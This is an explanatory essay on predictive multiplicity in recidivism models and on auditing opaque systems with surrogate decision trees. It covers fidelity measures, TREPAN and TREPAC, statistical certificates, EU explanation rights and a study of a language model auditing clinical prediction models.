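The strict tree is a single leaf that predicts re-offending for everyone, and it is right about 34 + 33 = 67 of the 100 people. The lenient tree has two leaves and is also right about 67. The two trees are equally accurate, but they disagree about 66 people.

This is the largest disagreement possible at that accuracy. With two possible predictions, two trees disagree about a person exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, and both are wrong about a share *b* of people, they disagree about

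*e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*

Suppose two trees each predict a yes-or-no outcome and are wrong about 33 percent of people. They disagree about 66 percent of people if they share no mistakes, and they never disagree if they make all the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, both trees would be wrong about roughly 11 percent of people, and they would disagree about roughly 44 percent.

The maximum average disagreement across a whole Rashomon set is lower than the maximum disagreement between one pair of models. If a share *a* of the models classifies a person correctly, two models drawn at random disagree about that person with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), which is never more than one half. Semenova and colleagues use this to derive an upper bound on average disagreement, which is about 47 percent for models whose error rates are within one percentage point of a best rate of 33 percent.

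Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun proposed two ways to measure the problem in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that can change when one other good model replaces a baseline model. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one good model than from the baseline. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) gives their results for COMPAS, where a model only 1 percent less accurate can change more than 17 percent of predictions, and 44 percent of predictions depend on the choice of model. These figures are for linear classifiers, so they may not hold for trees.

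Conflicting predictions can affect some racial groups more than others. In Marx and colleagues' data on violent re-offending, good models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9 percent of African-American defendants and 37.2 percent of white defendants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which studied risk scores for re-arrest, found an ambiguity of 39 percent for African Americans, 49 percent for white people and 98 percent for Hispanic people. The worst-affected group evidently depends on the data and the kind of model.

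Ambiguity can exaggerate the problem because it counts a person as affected even if only one model in a billion gives them a different prediction. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), ambiguity reached about 50 percent and then levelled off as ε increased. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) builds on self-consistency, a measure of how stable a person's prediction is when the same procedure learns from different samples of equal size. This measure separates people who get the same prediction from nearly all models from people whose prediction is close to a coin toss.

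### What a person can object to

Suppose the court uses the strict tree and detains a woman with one earlier offence, whom the lenient tree would have classified as safe to release. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites Emily Black and colleagues' term for such cases, a "crisis of justifiability". The court can show her the rule that produced the prediction, but the rule doesn't explain why the court chose this tree over the lenient one.

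The court might reply that it has to use some tree, and that it chose one in advance and applies it to everyone. This is a fair answer to the woman's complaint that another tree would have favoured her, since someone could find a model that reverses almost any decision. But it does not justify the choice between these two trees. The strict tree leads the court to detain 33 people who would not re-offend, and the lenient tree leads it to release 33 who would, so she can reasonably expect the court to defend its preference.

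She can also object that the evidence about her is too weak. Half of the people with records like hers re-offended, so the data don't support calling her a high risk. This objection would have little force if 99 percent of good trees had agreed about her. A court could therefore report the share of good trees that agree with each prediction, and have a judge look for more information when the trees are divided.

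An objection about discrimination is more specific. If an equally accurate tree has a smaller gap between groups, members of the disadvantaged group can point to it as the tree the court should have preferred. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* describes searching for such alternatives as one of the main uses of Rashomon sets. But *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research showing that group fairness requirements can make predictions for individuals more arbitrary, which people affected by such systems tend to see as unfair.

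Some methods reduce the conflict by adjusting two models' predictions wherever they differ substantially, or by combining many models into one, but the result may no longer be a readable tree. Another approach is to keep the trees and choose a decision that is acceptable under all of them. Bonasera and Pisinger (2026), in *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization*, do this for a restaurant deciding how much to order. A court could similarly detain people only when nearly all good trees predict re-offending. In the example, it would then release all 66 people with three or fewer earlier offences, including the 33 who go on to re-offend.

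## Surrogate trees and how faithful they are

If an institution refuses to replace its opaque system with a decision tree, even a good one, an auditor can still train a surrogate tree to imitate the system. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree's output matches the system's. Accuracy instead compares outputs with actual outcomes.

Suppose a lender's system is right about 600 of 1,000 finished loans. The table compares a surrogate with a baseline tree trained on the loans themselves.

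| | Agrees with the system where it is right (600 loans) | Agrees with the system where it is wrong (400 loans) | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | 570 | 380 | 95% | 59% |
| Baseline tree | 500 | 150 | 65% | 75% |

The surrogate is right about 570 loans that the system also gets right and 20 that the system gets wrong. It describes the system well, but the system predicts repayment poorly. The baseline tree predicts repayment much better but is a poor description of the system. With only two possible answers, a surrogate's accuracy can differ from the system's by at most the share of cases on which they disagree, which is 5 percentage points here. Raising the surrogate's fidelity further would only make it match the system more closely, including its mistakes.

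The main example in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* is a real case of this kind, a random forest that predicts which patients have a high risk of diabetes. Its F1 score is only 0.24 out of 1. This score combines the share of flagged patients who are at high risk with the share of high-risk patients the forest flags. Even a surrogate that matched the forest perfectly would therefore be a poor guide to diabetes risk.

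### How TREPAN extracts a tree

An auditor who builds a surrogate can always get more training data by inventing a case and querying the system. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), uses this to extract trees from neural networks. An ordinary algorithm has fewer cases to work with at each level of the tree. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets describes 303 heart patients, so three rounds of even splits would leave about 38 in each group. TREPAN fills such gaps with queries:

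1. It replaces the real outcomes in the training data with the network's answers.
2. It picks the leaf where a split could raise fidelity the most. To do this, it multiplies the share of cases that reach a leaf by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf with 40 percent of cases and 10 percent disagreement scores 0.04, ahead of one with 10 percent of cases and 30 percent disagreement, which scores 0.03.
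3. If fewer than 1,000 cases reach the leaf, it generates artificial ones that satisfy every condition on the path and queries the network about them.
4. It chooses a question by information gain ratio, as C4.5 does, and then tries to improve it by adding conditions. The result can be a question such as whether at least two of three conditions hold.
5. It stops splitting a leaf once queries show that the network almost certainly gives at least 95 percent of cases there the same answer. The whole tree can have at most 15 questions.

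Craven and Shavlik compared these trees with C4.5 trees, which learned from the real outcomes.

| Data | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

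The surrogates were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four datasets, although the difference on the promoter data could be due to chance. They were also smaller. On the protein data, the average C4.5 tree had 155 questions and the average TREPAN tree had 10. On the promoter data, the surrogate's predictions matched the real outcomes more often than they matched the network's predictions, so an accurate surrogate is not necessarily faithful to the network.

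TREPAN's artificial cases can be unrealistic because the algorithm draws each feature separately. Suppose 10 percent of a lender's applicants are under 25 and 20 percent have spent at least 15 years in their current job. Almost nobody belongs to both groups, but about 2 percent of the artificial applicants would. Questions far down the tree may then reflect how the system treats combinations of features that real applicants almost never have.

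### Better sampling and what it guarantees

The algorithm in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* reduces this problem by dividing the training data into overlapping clusters, each with its own average and spread for every feature. Young applicants with short careers might form one cluster and older applicants with long careers another. The algorithm picks a cluster at random and then draws an applicant from it, which makes implausible combinations rarer. Some remain because features still vary independently within a cluster.

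It also samples directly from the region that leads to a given leaf. An earlier method, Breiman and Shang's "born-again" trees, generates cases from the whole population and throws away those that don't reach the leaf. If only 1 percent do, that method needs about 100,000 draws to get 1,000 usable cases.

In one comparison, the new algorithm's trees were more faithful than CART trees on all 12 tasks. CART learned only from the system's answers for the original training cases. For a random forest trained on 569 breast cancer cases, the gap was small, with F1 scores of 0.957 for the new algorithm and 0.945 for CART. For a forest trained on 97 prostate cancer cases, it was larger, at 0.900 and 0.818. The new algorithm's extra queries probably help most when there are few real cases.

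The researchers also prove that, as the number of queries grows, the extracted tree approaches the tree a greedy algorithm would build with unlimited data. That tree can be very different from the audited system. In the earlier example of 100 people, suppose a system flags exactly those for whom A and B differ. If the queries have the same mix of features, a greedy algorithm again stops after splitting on C, and its tree's fidelity stays at 60 percent however many queries it makes. An algorithm for optimal trees would find the tree that agrees with the system every time. A certificate of optimality for a surrogate means that no other permitted tree has a better combination of fidelity and size on the queried cases.

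### What 95 percent fidelity can hide

Suppose a surrogate agrees with a lender's system on 9,500 of 10,000 applicants. The system refuses all self-employed people, but the auditor left employment type out of the surrogate to keep it simple. The applicants include 400 self-employed people with otherwise good records.

| Applicants | Number | Disagreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, otherwise good record | 400 | 400 | 0% |
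| Everyone else | 9,600 | 100 | 99% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

The surrogate tree predicts approval for all 400 applicants, but the system refuses every one. A reader who relied on the tree would miss the rule that matters most to these applicants.

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) defines a leaf's fidelity as the estimated probability that the system gives the same answer as the leaf. This can reveal an unreliable leaf, but it would not help here if the self-employed applicants were spread across several leaves. Suppose the surrogate has five leaves with 2,000 people each. Four predict approval, and each contains 100 of the self-employed applicants. The fifth predicts refusal and contains the other 100 disagreements. Every leaf then has a fidelity of 95 percent. The auditor therefore has to calculate fidelity separately for each group that might receive different treatment,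 including groups defined by features the tree does not use.

High fidelity is also easy to achieve when a system nearly always gives the same answer. If a fraud detector flags 500 of 10,000 payments, a tree with a single leaf that flags nothing has 95 percent fidelity. Its F1 score for flagged payments is zero, so F1 is the better measure for rare answers.

Each of these figures describes only the cases it was measured on. A surrogate that is faithful on artificial applicants may be less faithful on real ones, and its fidelity can fall when the mix of applicants changes. Certifying a fidelity figure for a whole population requires a large enough random sample.

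### The same answers for different reasons

Two models can agree almost everywhere and still use different information. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has been in their job for less than a year. Among 1,000 applicants, the combinations of age and employment look like this:

| | Less than a year in the job | A year or more in the job |
|---|---|---|
| **Under 25** | 300 | 10 |
| **25 or older** | 10 | 680 |

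A surrogate that refuses everyone under 25 disagrees with the lender's system about only 20 of 1,000 people, so its fidelity is 98 percent. A reader might conclude that the lender discriminates by age, although the lender's rule does not use age. If those 20 people, who have unusual combinations of traits, were missing from the data, the surrogate would match the system perfectly and the auditor could not tell its rule from the lender's actual one.

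The auditor can distinguish between the two explanations by submitting the same application twice and changing only the age. If the answer never changes, the system does not use age. But some of these applications will describe very unusual people, and a complex system may treat them in ways that don't matter for real applicants.

Rudin sees this confusion in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, which COMPAS does use, and that the relationship between age and the score does not seem to be linear. COMPAS may therefore depend on race only through these correlations. She would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Her objection does not affect the gap in error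 rates between Black and white defendants, which ProPublica measured directly.

Correlated features can mislead the audited system too. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* describes a controller that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The right move should not depend on the cart's position, but the extracted tree used it. The simulations always began from a similar place, so position was closely correlated with velocity and the controller could use either. The tree gave the researchers good reason to expect the controller to do badly from a different starting point.

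### Trees that change from run to run

An auditor who extracts a tree twice from the same system may get two different trees, because each run uses a different random sample of queries. Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, explain that small differences grow because the threshold in an upper question determines which cases reach the questions below it. If that threshold moves slightly, the lower thresholds can move further, and a lower question may even switch to another feature.

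Lu and Lee prove that each split stabilizes as the number of queries grows, provided that there is a single best split, the algorithm is greedy, and the queries are spread uniformly over the range of possible inputs. Uniform queries may reduce fidelity for real applicants, because rare combinations of features count as much as common ones. Lu and Lee also note that uniform sampling becomes inefficient with many features, although they found that it works well with fewer than 20 continuous ones. Their algorithm repeats the search for each split with fresh queries and keeps the most frequent choice.

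*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* measures the problem on the diabetes forest. The researchers extracted ten trees and counted, for each pair, how many questions in the same position used the same feature and threshold.

| Queries per split | New algorithm | Born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 52% identical | 22% identical |
| 20,000 | 67% identical | 25% identical |

Even with 20,000 queries per split, a third of the questions differed between trees. This measure is strict because two trees can contain the same questions in a different order and make the same predictions. But a reader who sees only one of the ten trees cannot tell which of its questions the others share. Surrogates also have Rashomon sets, meaning sets of different trees that are about equally faithful, so an audited party that chooses its own surrogate may choose a flattering one.

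### What fidelity costs in size

Larger surrogate trees can usually follow a system more closely. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) let extracted trees control the cart and pole in place of the original controller, which had scored 200 points. A tree with 31 nodes (counting both questions and leaves) scored 190, and one with 7 nodes scored 152.

Some simple rules require large trees. If a system approves anyone who meets at least five of ten conditions, a tree that tests one condition at a time needs 462 leaves to reproduce the rule exactly, because its branches have to cover every combination that could still reach five. TREPAN can express the rule as one question with two leaves, although the reader still has to check ten conditions.

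### A blinded audit of 32 clinical models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether a language model could describe opaque systems and find their flaws by querying them. Their surrogates are formulas, not trees, but they show the same trade-off between fidelity and size.

The researchers used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients. They trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. They kept these eight models as clean examples and made three flawed copies of each. In one copy, the predicted risk was too low for a subgroup of patients. In another, a known risk factor lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. The third had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary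 age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run calculations and get predictions for any patient it invented, but it could not inspect the models' internals. The prompt called for a list of three kinds of problems, which matched the planted flaws, but did not mention that any flaws had been planted. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging the answers before the first run, and a program applied them.

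For each model, GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula that adds up terms, such as a weight for each year of age. The researchers compared each formula with one that an analyst had fitted to the same model.

| | GPT-6 Astra's surrogates | Analyst's surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the models' risk scores reproduced (mean *R*²) | 97.6% | 95.9% |
| Number of terms | 128 (median) | 42 |

The language model's formula had three times as many terms and reduced the unexplained variation from 4.1 to 2.4 percent. About 25 of those terms multiplied two inputs together, which makes them harder to read than separate effects. Liu and Yang say a clinician could not take in such a surrogate at a glance, but its claims can be tested. The comparison does not show how much fidelity a shorter formula from the language model would have lost.

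GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs for each model always agreed, so in effect it found 23 of 24 flaws, which gives a 95 percent interval of 80 to 99 percent for its success rate. The flaw it missed was the weakest of the reversed risk factors. It listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

The rest of the list was less useful. Of the 1,089 reported problems the program could check, 60 percent failed a test of the model's average behaviour. Most of these were real effects too small to pass, but 15 percent of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model at all. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models.

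The researchers wrote a script to look for the three kinds of flaw, and it found all 24. The script had the advantage of a list of established risk factors, but the researchers had also told the language model which kinds of problem to report. The study therefore does not show how well the model would find a kind of flaw it had not been told about.

Liu and Yang also tested whether faithful descriptions lead to medical discoveries. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, such as two symptoms that together raise the risk more than expected. Only 11 percent held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of random pairs. Much of what GPT-6 Astra found was noise that the clean models had learned from their training data.

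### Rudin's objection and a defence of surrogates

Rudin argues that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the system everywhere, people could use the surrogate and discard the system. A surrogate with 90 percent fidelity disagrees with the system in a tenth of cases, and she concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the system. They also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

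This is a strong argument against a lender that offers a surrogate as a substitute for transparency, since the lender could use a readable model instead. It is less convincing against an outside auditor, who cannot make the lender change its system and may only be able to query it. An auditor can also find where the surrogate and the lender's model disagree by running both on the same cases. It is harder to detect when the two agree for different reasons, because comparing their outputs on ordinary cases may never reveal this.

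The main defence of surrogates is that even an imperfect one can expose a serious fault. Bastani and colleagues trained random forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included the time until it returned, which no doctor could know in advance. They repeated this with ten random divisions of the data, each time extracting a tree with only seven nodes. All ten trees used the time until recurrence, and six split on it first.

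The diabetes tree exposed a fault that nobody had planted. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it predicted low risk for those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. The researchers confirmed the pattern in both the data and the forest. A hospital that relied on the forest might have withdrawn preventive care from patients whom that care was helping.

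In cases like these, the tree only has to suggest what to check. The auditor can then query the system directly, and a false alarm takes some time to rule out. A tree that shows no problem is much weaker evidence. When Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from ten forests that predicted students' grades, gender appeared in the trees from seven. In the other three forests, the average predictions for male and female students still differed by 0.11 to 0.32 points on a 20-point scale. Their trees left gender out because its effect was smaller, so an auditor relying on them would have missed it.

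### Whether a surrogate can provide the reason for a refusal

A person refused credit needs a reason that is true in her own case. The leading European judgment is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, about the Austrian customer who could not get a phone contract. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data when a decision relies solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. The main purpose of this right is to let them challenge the decision.

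The words "actually applied" are a problem for surrogates because a surrogate describes a different procedure with similar results. According to the Austrian court, the information that Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. The company said it had given certain data about her equal weight. The Court of Justice replied that the company must explain how it arrived at the actual assessment, so a simple and plausible account that leads to a different result is not enough.

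The judgment does not mention surrogate trees. A surrogate can still help a lender find the kind of statement the court suggested, about how different data would have changed the result, provided the lender checks that statement on the real system.

The loan applicant from the earlier example has a missed payment, an income of €3,400 and a new job. According to the surrogate for the lender's system, she would need both a clean record and at least a year in her job for approval. The lender can run its actual system on her application with each change alone and then with both. If only the version with both changes leads to approval, the lender can truthfully tell her so, whatever the surrogate's overall fidelity. If the lender only prints the surrogate's path, she learns about the missed payment and may wrongly assume that a clean record alone would have been enough.

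The EU AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, agentliability-eu's guide for companies, an affected person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender probably could not meet this duty with an unchecked surrogate either, because the lender would misstate those elements if the tree used the wrong features.

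It is unclear whether refused applicants can already use this right. Under *Article 113* of the amended Act, the law has generally applied since 2 August 2026, but some rules are postponed to December 2027, including those that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk. Until then, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

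## Guarantees an auditor can get from queries

An auditor needs a statistical certificate to conclude anything about a surrogate's fidelity on all the cases a system will receive. The simplest certificate works for any system that answers queries and any surrogate, whatever algorithm produced it.

### Certifying a finished tree

The auditor first fixes the tree, then draws *n* new cases at random from the population of interest and counts how often the tree and the system disagree. With probability at least 1 − δ,

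true disagreement ≤ observed disagreement + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

True disagreement is the share of the whole population for which the two give different answers. The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent draws is likely to be from its true value. At 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 1.2 for 10,000.

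Suppose the tree and a lender's system disagree about 50 of 1,000 new applicants. The auditor can be 95 percent confident that they disagree about at most 8.9 percent of all applicants. The size of the tree and the complexity of the system don't affect this limit. The formula is cautious because it has to cover disagreement rates near one half, where chance has the largest effect. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution lowers the limit to about 6.3 percent. If there were no disagreements among the 1,000 applicants, the exact calculation would give a limit of 0.3 percent, compared with 3.9 percent from the formula.

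An auditor can also choose the guarantee first and then calculate how many cases it requires. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) does this for automata, simple machines that process a sequence one item at a time, and the same calculation works for trees. Suppose the auditor wants to accept a tree if it agrees with the system on at least 95 percent of the sample, and can tolerate true agreement as low as 93 percent. The auditor then needs 3,745 cases and accepts the tree if there are no more than 187 disagreements. A tree whose true agreement is below 93 percent has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. A tree that passes may still differ from the system on rare inputs.

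The certificate applies only to the input distribution, the mix of cases from which the auditor drew the sample, and not to each group separately. If 400 of 10,000 sampled applicants are self-employed, the margin for them is 6.1 points, compared with 1.2 for everyone. For the limits on ten such groups to all hold at once with 95 percent confidence, the auditor has to use δ = 0.005 for each, which raises the margin to 8.1 points.

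### Why the cases must be fresh

The formula assumes that the sampled cases did not influence the choice of tree, so the auditor cannot apply it to the queries used to build the tree, for the same reason that accuracy on training data can be misleading.

The same problem arises more subtly when the auditor revises a tree that failed its test. The old test cases influenced the revision, so the next test needs new ones. Even with new cases, each retest gives a bad tree another chance to pass by luck. With five independent tests at 95 percent confidence, the chance that at least one limit is wrong can reach 23 percent. Using δ = 0.01 for each test keeps that chance at or below 5 percent and raises the margin for 1,000 cases from 3.9 to 4.8 percentage points.

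*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) turns this into a general rule for searches in which a model stands in for expensive measurements. Researchers may use the model freely to propose candidates, but only real measurements may count towards certifying one. A bad model can then waste measurements but cannot invalidate the certificate. The paper also constructs a case in which a procedure that counts the model's predictions as measurements is certain to certify the wrong candidate.

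An auditor could break the rule by accident. Suppose a vendor's query limit leaves 300 of 1,000 test cases unanswered, and the auditor fills the gaps with the surrogate's predictions. Those 300 cases automatically count as agreements. If the surrogate is wrong about 70 of the other 700, the auditor reports 7 percent disagreement, but the rate among the cases actually answered is 10 percent.

### When the system changes

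A certificate applies to the version of the system that answered the queries. If an update changes the answers for 3 percent of applicants, the limit of 8.9 percent rises to 11.9 percent, because each changed answer can add at most one disagreement. However, an outside auditor usually doesn't know how many answers an update changed. The auditor can retest with a new random sample, which avoids the risk that a vendor could have recorded the old test cases and preserved those answers while changing others.

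In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate for every model the company could switch to without changing its answers to the auditor's queries. This is possible only if the auditor can limit which models the company might use. Otherwise, the company could keep the audited answers and change all the others.

### TREPAC

The fresh-sample certificate requires queries that the auditor does not use to build the tree. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2025) presents TREPAC, an algorithm designed to give a guarantee from the training queries alone. It relies on the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

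A class of trees is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if a single algorithm can learn any target in the class, under any input distribution, from enough random cases with the target's answers. With probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"), the algorithm must return a tree that disagrees with the target on at most a share ε of cases ("approximately"). In an audit, the target is the opaque system.

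The number of queries depends on how many trees the algorithm can choose from. The argument is easiest to follow for trees that match every answer in the sample:

1. Call a tree bad if its true disagreement with the system is more than ε.
2. A bad tree matches the system on one random case with probability below 1 − ε, and on all *m* cases with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most *e*^(−ε*m*).
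3. If the class contains |*H*| trees, the chance that any bad tree matches all *m* cases is at most |*H*| × *e*^(−ε*m*).
4. This is no more than δ if *m* ≥ ln(|*H*| / δ) / ε.

With that many queries, the auditor can trust any tree in the class that matches all the answers. Real trees rarely do, so Ozaki and colleagues extended the result to trees with up to *k* mistakes in the sample. Their published theorem requires

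*m* ≥ ln(|*H*| (*k* + 1) / (δ ε^*k*)) / ε + *k*

TREPAC takes a sample of this size and gets the system's answers. It then grows a tree greedily, choosing splits by entropy, which measures how mixed a group is and behaves much like Gini impurity. A tree with *n* questions has *n* + 1 leaves, so the algorithm allows each leaf *k* / (*n* + 1) mistakes and considers splitting only leaves that exceed this limit. It stops when no such leaf remains, when the tree has *n* questions, or when the whole tree makes at most *k* mistakes.

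### "He" or "she"

Ozaki and colleagues tried TREPAC on four language models from 2018 and 2019, the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. These models fill in a missing word. The researchers gave them sentences of the form "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer" and recorded whether "he" or "she" was the more likely completion. The 360 sentences covered every combination of five periods of birth, nine locations and eight occupations. The tree could test for any of these 22 options.

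With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the researchers extracted 16 trees from each model, using 3 to 18 questions and allowing up to 15 mistakes. Occupation mattered most. The most common rule predicted "she" for nurses, and other frequent rules predicted "he" for industrialists, footballers and boxers. These findings match those of an earlier study of the same models by Blum and colleagues, which extracted rules with a different method.

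Because there are only 360 sentences, the researchers could also compare the trees with the models on every one. The next table shows average results from a revised version of the paper by Ozaki and colleagues, for 10-question trees built from samples of 409 sentences, including repeats.

| Model | Disagreement in the sample | Disagreement on all 360 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 2.0% | 5.6% |
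| BERT-base | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| BERT-large | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The trees were far more faithful than the guarantee required, since ε = 0.2 allows a tree to disagree with the model on 72 sentences and the worst average was about 20. Disagreement was two to four times higher on the full set of sentences than on the sample, which shows why an auditor should not report fidelity measured on the training queries.

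### Whether TREPAC's guarantee holds

Querying all 360 possible sentences would give the exact fidelity, so the experiment did not need a statistical guarantee. The published paper's sample sizes go up to 479, but a random sample of that size contains many repeats and misses about 95 sentences on average. At the speed the researchers report, querying every sentence would take 10 to 20 minutes per model. Sampling becomes useful for larger templates, since three more blanks with 20 options each would produce 2.88 million sentences.

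In either case, the certificate would cover only random sentences from this template. A model might choose pronouns differently in a real biography.

Ozaki and colleagues assume realizability, meaning that the audited model exactly equals some tree in the class. A tree with three questions is unlikely to match a model exactly. But the argument about bad trees does not use this assumption. It covers any tree in the class that makes at most *k* mistakes in the sample, whatever kind of system gave the answers. Realizability only ensures that such a tree exists, so an auditor who has found one can drop the assumption. Without such a tree, the auditor has no guarantee. In the experiments, trees needed 18 questions to make no mistakes in the sample for all four models and at least 10 to make five or fewer. The theorem does not cover the smaller trees that made more than *k* mistakes.

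To calculate the sample size, Ozaki and colleagues take |*H*|, the number of possible trees with *n* questions, to be *n*^22. But *n*^22 is the number of ways to assign each of the 22 options to one of *n* places. A tree with *n* questions can have Catalan(*n*) shapes, where Catalan(*n*) is the *n*th Catalan number (five for *n* = 3). Each question can be about any of the 22 options, so the number of trees is Catalan(*n*) × 22^*n*. This assumes, as the paper does, that the branch leading to a leaf determines its prediction. If every leaf can have either prediction, the count is 2^(*n*+1) times as large.

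The following table shows how many queries the formula requires for trees without mistakes.

| Questions in the tree | Published sample size | With the direct count | With free choice of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 132 | 66 | 80 |
| 6 | 209 | 129 | 153 |
| 10 | 265 | 215 | 253 |
| 18 | 329 | 390 | 456 |

The published numbers of queries are higher than necessary for small trees and too low for trees with 18 questions, the size at which the trees made no mistakes. Using (1 − ε)^*m* without rounding it up still requires 350 queries for the direct count, so the conservative formula doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

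When the tree is allowed mistakes (*k* above zero), the proof must add up the probabilities that a bad tree makes each number of mistakes from 0 to *k*. The probability of exactly *j* mistakes includes a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *m* cases the tree gets wrong. The published proof includes these coefficients in one line and drops them in the next, although they can be very large. For example, there are about 10^28 ways to choose 15 cases from 479.

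For trees with 18 questions and up to 15 mistakes, an exact calculation with the paper's own count of trees gives a requirement of 494 queries, not the published 479. With 479 queries, the calculated upper limit on the chance of failure is above 100 percent, so there is no guarantee. Some other published figures, such as the 187 queries for trees with three questions and up to five mistakes, are still large enough because another step in the proof is overcautious.

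The revised version restores the coefficients and raises the largest sample size from 479 to 546, but its last step replaces *m* on one side of an inequality with *k*/ε, which is smaller, so the conclusion does not follow. A sample of 546 is still enough for the paper's count of trees, but the direct count requires about 556. An auditor who wants to allow mistakes can avoid these problems by calculating the binomial probabilities on a computer.

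Even with a correct proof, this kind of guarantee takes many queries because it has to cover every tree the algorithm might have chosen. If the tree is already fixed, 11 fresh cases without a disagreement are enough for the same guarantee of at most 20 percent disagreement with 90 percent confidence, because 0.8^11 is below 0.1. With five disagreements in 100 fresh cases, Hoeffding's formula gives an upper limit of 15.7 percent at the same confidence. An auditor with a few hundred queries will therefore usually do better by setting some aside to test the finished tree.

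### Systems that return explanations

Queries can reveal more if the system gives reasons for its answers. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how much such reasons help an auditor determine whether a system is sensitive to a feature, meaning that changing only that feature can change the answer.

Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of cases that differ only in that feature. If the answer changes for at least 1 percent of such pairs, 300 random pairs have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. This works for any system, but it takes 600 queries and can miss a feature that matters only in rare cases.

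Suppose the system is a decision tree and truthfully returns the path for each case. Yadav and colleagues prove that the auditor can then determine whether the tree uses the feature, with a number of queries proportional to its number of nodes (questions and leaves). The auditor looks for the feature on each path. If it isn't there, the auditor changes the case so that it takes the other branch at one of the questions, avoiding paths already seen. Each query therefore reveals a new path, and the tree has one path per leaf.

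Three queries are enough to show that the loan tree from the first section doesn't use sex. A query for an applicant without a missed payment reveals the first path. Adding a missed payment leads to the question about income, and trying one income above €3,000 and one below reveals the other two paths. The three paths cover every possible applicant, and none includes a question about sex.

Yadav and colleagues ran their method 1,000 times on trees of different sizes. Three of the trees, each 15 questions deep, show how much the results vary.

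| Data | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

These averages come from trees that all used the feature in question, so the auditor could stop at the first path that contained it. To show that a feature is absent, the auditor would have to see every path, about 515 for the credit tree.

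A feature can also appear on a path without affecting any answer, for example if both branches of its question lead to the same prediction. The method would still report that the tree is sensitive to the feature, because it detects whether the tree uses a feature, not whether the feature changes the prediction. An auditor who has collected every path can check the difference, because the paths together are the complete tree. For the same reason, the company may have to reveal its whole model to prove that one feature is missing. Yadav and colleagues suggest that cryptographic proofs might eventually avoid this.

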